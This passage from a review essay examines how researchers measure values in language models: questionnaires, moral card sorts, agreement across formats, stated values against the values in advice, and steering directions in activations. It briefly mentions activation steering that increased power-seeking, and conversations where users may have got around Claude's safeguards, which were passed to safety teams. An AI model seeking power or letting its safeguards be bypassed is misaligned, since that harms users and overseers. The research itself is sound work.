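The new system did best on the first and third measures but slightly worse on the second. Its fit of 0.68 is well below the usual minimum of 0.90. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because the values came from its own list and a program matched them to Schwartz's categories by meaning. The safety predictions had wide margins, from 9 to 16 percentage points either way. In a third test, the researchers trained models towards a target set of values under each system. The new system gave slightly better harmlessness scores and almost identical helpfulness scores. These results are fairly good evidence that Schwartz's groups fit models' text poorly, but weaker evidence that the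 five factors are the right replacement.

### Human tests given to models

Language models' answers to psychological questionnaires often lack the structure found in people's answers. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviews studies in which models agreed that they were extroverts and also that they were introverts. Factors found in people's answers to personality tests fitted models' answers poorly, and models' answers to value questionnaires correlated in ways that contradicted the theory behind the questionnaires. In one set of moral dilemmas, merely relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Even a clear pattern may be misleading, because a model may have learned a well-known questionnaire from its training text. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity that researchers mistake for a psychological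 attribute.

Some failures may come from the questionnaires rather than the models. Lin reports that an earlier study by Ye's group inferred values from models' free text and largely recovered Schwartz's circle. That result and the poor fit in the table above could both be right, because the circle requires only that neighbouring values go together, while the test of fit required values to fall into distinct groups.

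Words for human traits can also be ambiguous when researchers apply them to models. Lin describes simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner what they believe are electric shocks. Models told to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models without that instruction. "Agreeable" can mean going along with the experimenter or being kind to the learner. The models' behaviour fits the second meaning, although Lin treats it as a reversal of the expected relation between agreeableness and obedience.

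In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people and 12 models to sort 140 moral statements into nine levels of priority. Each level had a fixed number of places, with only eight at the top, so no person or model could rate everything as important. Each model did the task ten times at each of two randomness settings.

The people's sorts revealed three main viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The researchers used these viewpoints to map how the statements relate to one another, and made a similar map for each model. Distances between statements on the people's map and each model's map had correlations of only −0.04 to 0.18.

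However, the human map reflects viewpoints found among 35 people, while each model's map reflects differences between repeated sorts by a single model. If a model gives nearly the same order every time, those differences may be mostly noise. In five of the 24 combinations of model and setting, the sorts varied too little to make a map. The researchers also made a simpler, more informative comparison between each model's average sort and the human viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the resemblance was weak on this measure too.

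A model can be consistent without resembling people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts were almost identical, but its map had practically no relation to the human one. Wording also mattered. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. Random variation is unlikely to explain this. Individual sorts with the same wording correlated at about 0.47, so averages of three should correlate at about 0.73 if wording made no difference.

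### From ratings to choices and advice

A profile of a model's values is more convincing if different ways of asking produce the same profile. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this agreement before combining any scores. It presented 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers.

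The formats could give very different results. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it compared responses in pairs, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the values in these three results would hide the differences.

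Overall, ratings predicted choices. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the higher-rated response was chosen at a median rate of about 73%, compared with 50% by chance. Ten of these also met the researchers' stricter conditions for a reliable result. In a separate test, every qualifying configuration chose its own earlier answer more often than the responses the researchers supplied. This was the strongest effect in the study, but it may reflect a bias toward the model's own style rather than its values.

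The evidence that value profiles transfer between formats was weaker. The median correlation between rankings of the ten Schwartz values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.43 for ratings and free answers, and only 0.04 for a standard values questionnaire and free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues don't treat even the higher figures as confirmed, because no configuration had enough answers with usable value scores. The program that scored the free answers found no value in almost half of them, while another program found several values in 96%. Low agreement between formats could therefore come from the scoring, the models or both.

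The values a model says it should promote also only partly match those in its advice. Rakshit and colleagues asked models which of Schwartz's ten values they should encourage or discourage when advising someone with a specific dilemma. The models then wrote the advice, and another model labelled the values in it. Across 500 dilemmas, the match between the stated and labelled values ranged from 0.44 to 0.48 for four models, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30.

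Reasoning before answering lowered the match between stated values and advice for three of the four models and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Editing the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did.

Part of the gap may come from the measure. If a model says it would encourage benevolence but its advice doesn't address it, this counts as a mismatch, although a short reply can't cover everything. The score also gives equal weight to encouraging a value, discouraging it and staying neutral, however rare each is. Suppose a model says it would encourage benevolence in 98 dilemmas, discourage it in one and stay neutral in one, but its advice encourages it in all 100. The advice matches the stated choice 98% of the time, but the score for benevolence is 0.33. This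 may help explain why benevolence and self-direction, which GPT-4o endorsed very often, scored close to random.

### What internal evidence can add

None of these studies identifies a state that produces the behaviour. To look for one, researchers can examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected models' responses to 26,334 questions from real users. For each of Schwartz's ten values, GPT-4o-mini separated the responses that expressed the value from those that did not. The researchers then calculated

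direction = average activations with the value − average activations without it.

If a model had only three activations, and they averaged (2, 5, 1) with the value and (2, 3, 1) without it, the direction would be the difference, (0, 2, 0). Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models the researchers studied, has 3,584 numbers at each step. They calculated an "intrinsic" direction from ordinary responses and a "prompted" direction from responses written under an instruction to prioritise the value.

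They then added each direction to Qwen's activations while it answered new questions. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the intrinsic directions raised scores for the corresponding values by an average of 1.7 points on a six-point scale, and the prompted directions raised them by 2.2. Beyond questionnaires, adding the direction for power increased power-seeking on a separate benchmark, while adding the one for benevolence reduced it.

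The two kinds of direction partly overlapped. With the shared part removed, the intrinsic direction raised questionnaire scores by only 0.5 points, while the prompted direction still raised them by 1.6. A map of the shared parts for all ten values roughly matched Schwartz's arrangement.

The extra part of the prompted directions was similar for every value and also made the model follow some instructions unrelated to values. A model told to value tradition may therefore be partly expressing tradition and partly following instructions. The same label would fit its response either way, much as "loyal" fits Karim's behaviour whether he acts from affection or fear. This strengthens the concern about Ye and colleagues' 693 test subjects, all of which had instructions about values.

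Labels alone can't provide the evidence that this kind of experiment does. Lin describes a theory that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists in the system and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. Han and colleagues changed something inside a model and observed the effect. Chetvergov and colleagues also examined activations, but only to see whether the activations could predict a model's answers. Prediction was more accurate after the model had begun to answer, which is unsurprising because the activations then contain the answer.

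Adding a direction shows that it can produce a certain kind of response, but not that it normally does. Removing it and seeing whether the behaviour disappears would be a stronger test. The directions also depend on the labels used to find them. If GPT-4o-mini applied "benevolence" both to warmth towards the user and to concern for other people affected, the direction would be an average of the two. Researchers could look for a separate direction for each and check whether adding one changes only the corresponding behaviour. The circular arrangement could also arise because a model learned from text which values people consider compatible, even if it isn't disposed to act on any of them.

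### Useful summaries or human categories?

Labels can be useful without revealing a cause. Huang and colleagues looked at rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", found conversations in which users might have got around Claude's safeguards, and passed these cases to Anthropic's safety teams. They did not need to know whether anything inside Claude corresponded to amorality. A company offering relationship advice may only want to know how often a chatbot recommends healthy boundaries. The cause matters more when conditions change. A chatbot that recommends boundaries because it was instructed to may stop when the company rewrites its instructions, even if its past responses looked the same as those of a chatbot that needed no instruction.

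Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models have value systems of their own. They gave 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, 150,000 queries each and compared the answers with survey data from about 95,000 people. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the range of human values. Most models were further from their closest matching country than any two countries were from each other.

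This is substantial evidence of a pattern that persists across many questions and differs from people's answers, but it does not identify what produces the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also report that about half of a representative group of models varied less than the population of any country. But each model's answers come from one system, so a fairer comparison would be with one person answering repeatedly. They base part of their case that models have a rigid core on a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer when predicting emojis. A learned tendency could produce these repeated errors without involving any value.

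The opposing view is that applying these words to a language model involves assumptions that may be false. Lin's example is a model that agrees with "I worry about the future". Human anxiety involves experiencing time, having a lasting self and facing threats to one's body, and researchers have not shown that any of these is true of current models. Loyalty raises a similar problem, since Ruth's depends on thirty years with a particular friend. A new list written for AI systems has the same problem, because "rationality" and "social responsibility" are human words too.

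Lin proposes developing computational analogues, which keep a concept's role in explaining behaviour but don't assume a human mechanism behind it. For example, researchers might define loyalty in a chatbot as continuing to serve one user's interests when someone else tells it to do otherwise. They could test whether this behaviour persists when the wording and format change, and then look for internal states that produce it. If the behaviour disappeared when they removed the chatbot's general tendency to follow instructions, "obedience" might be a better label.
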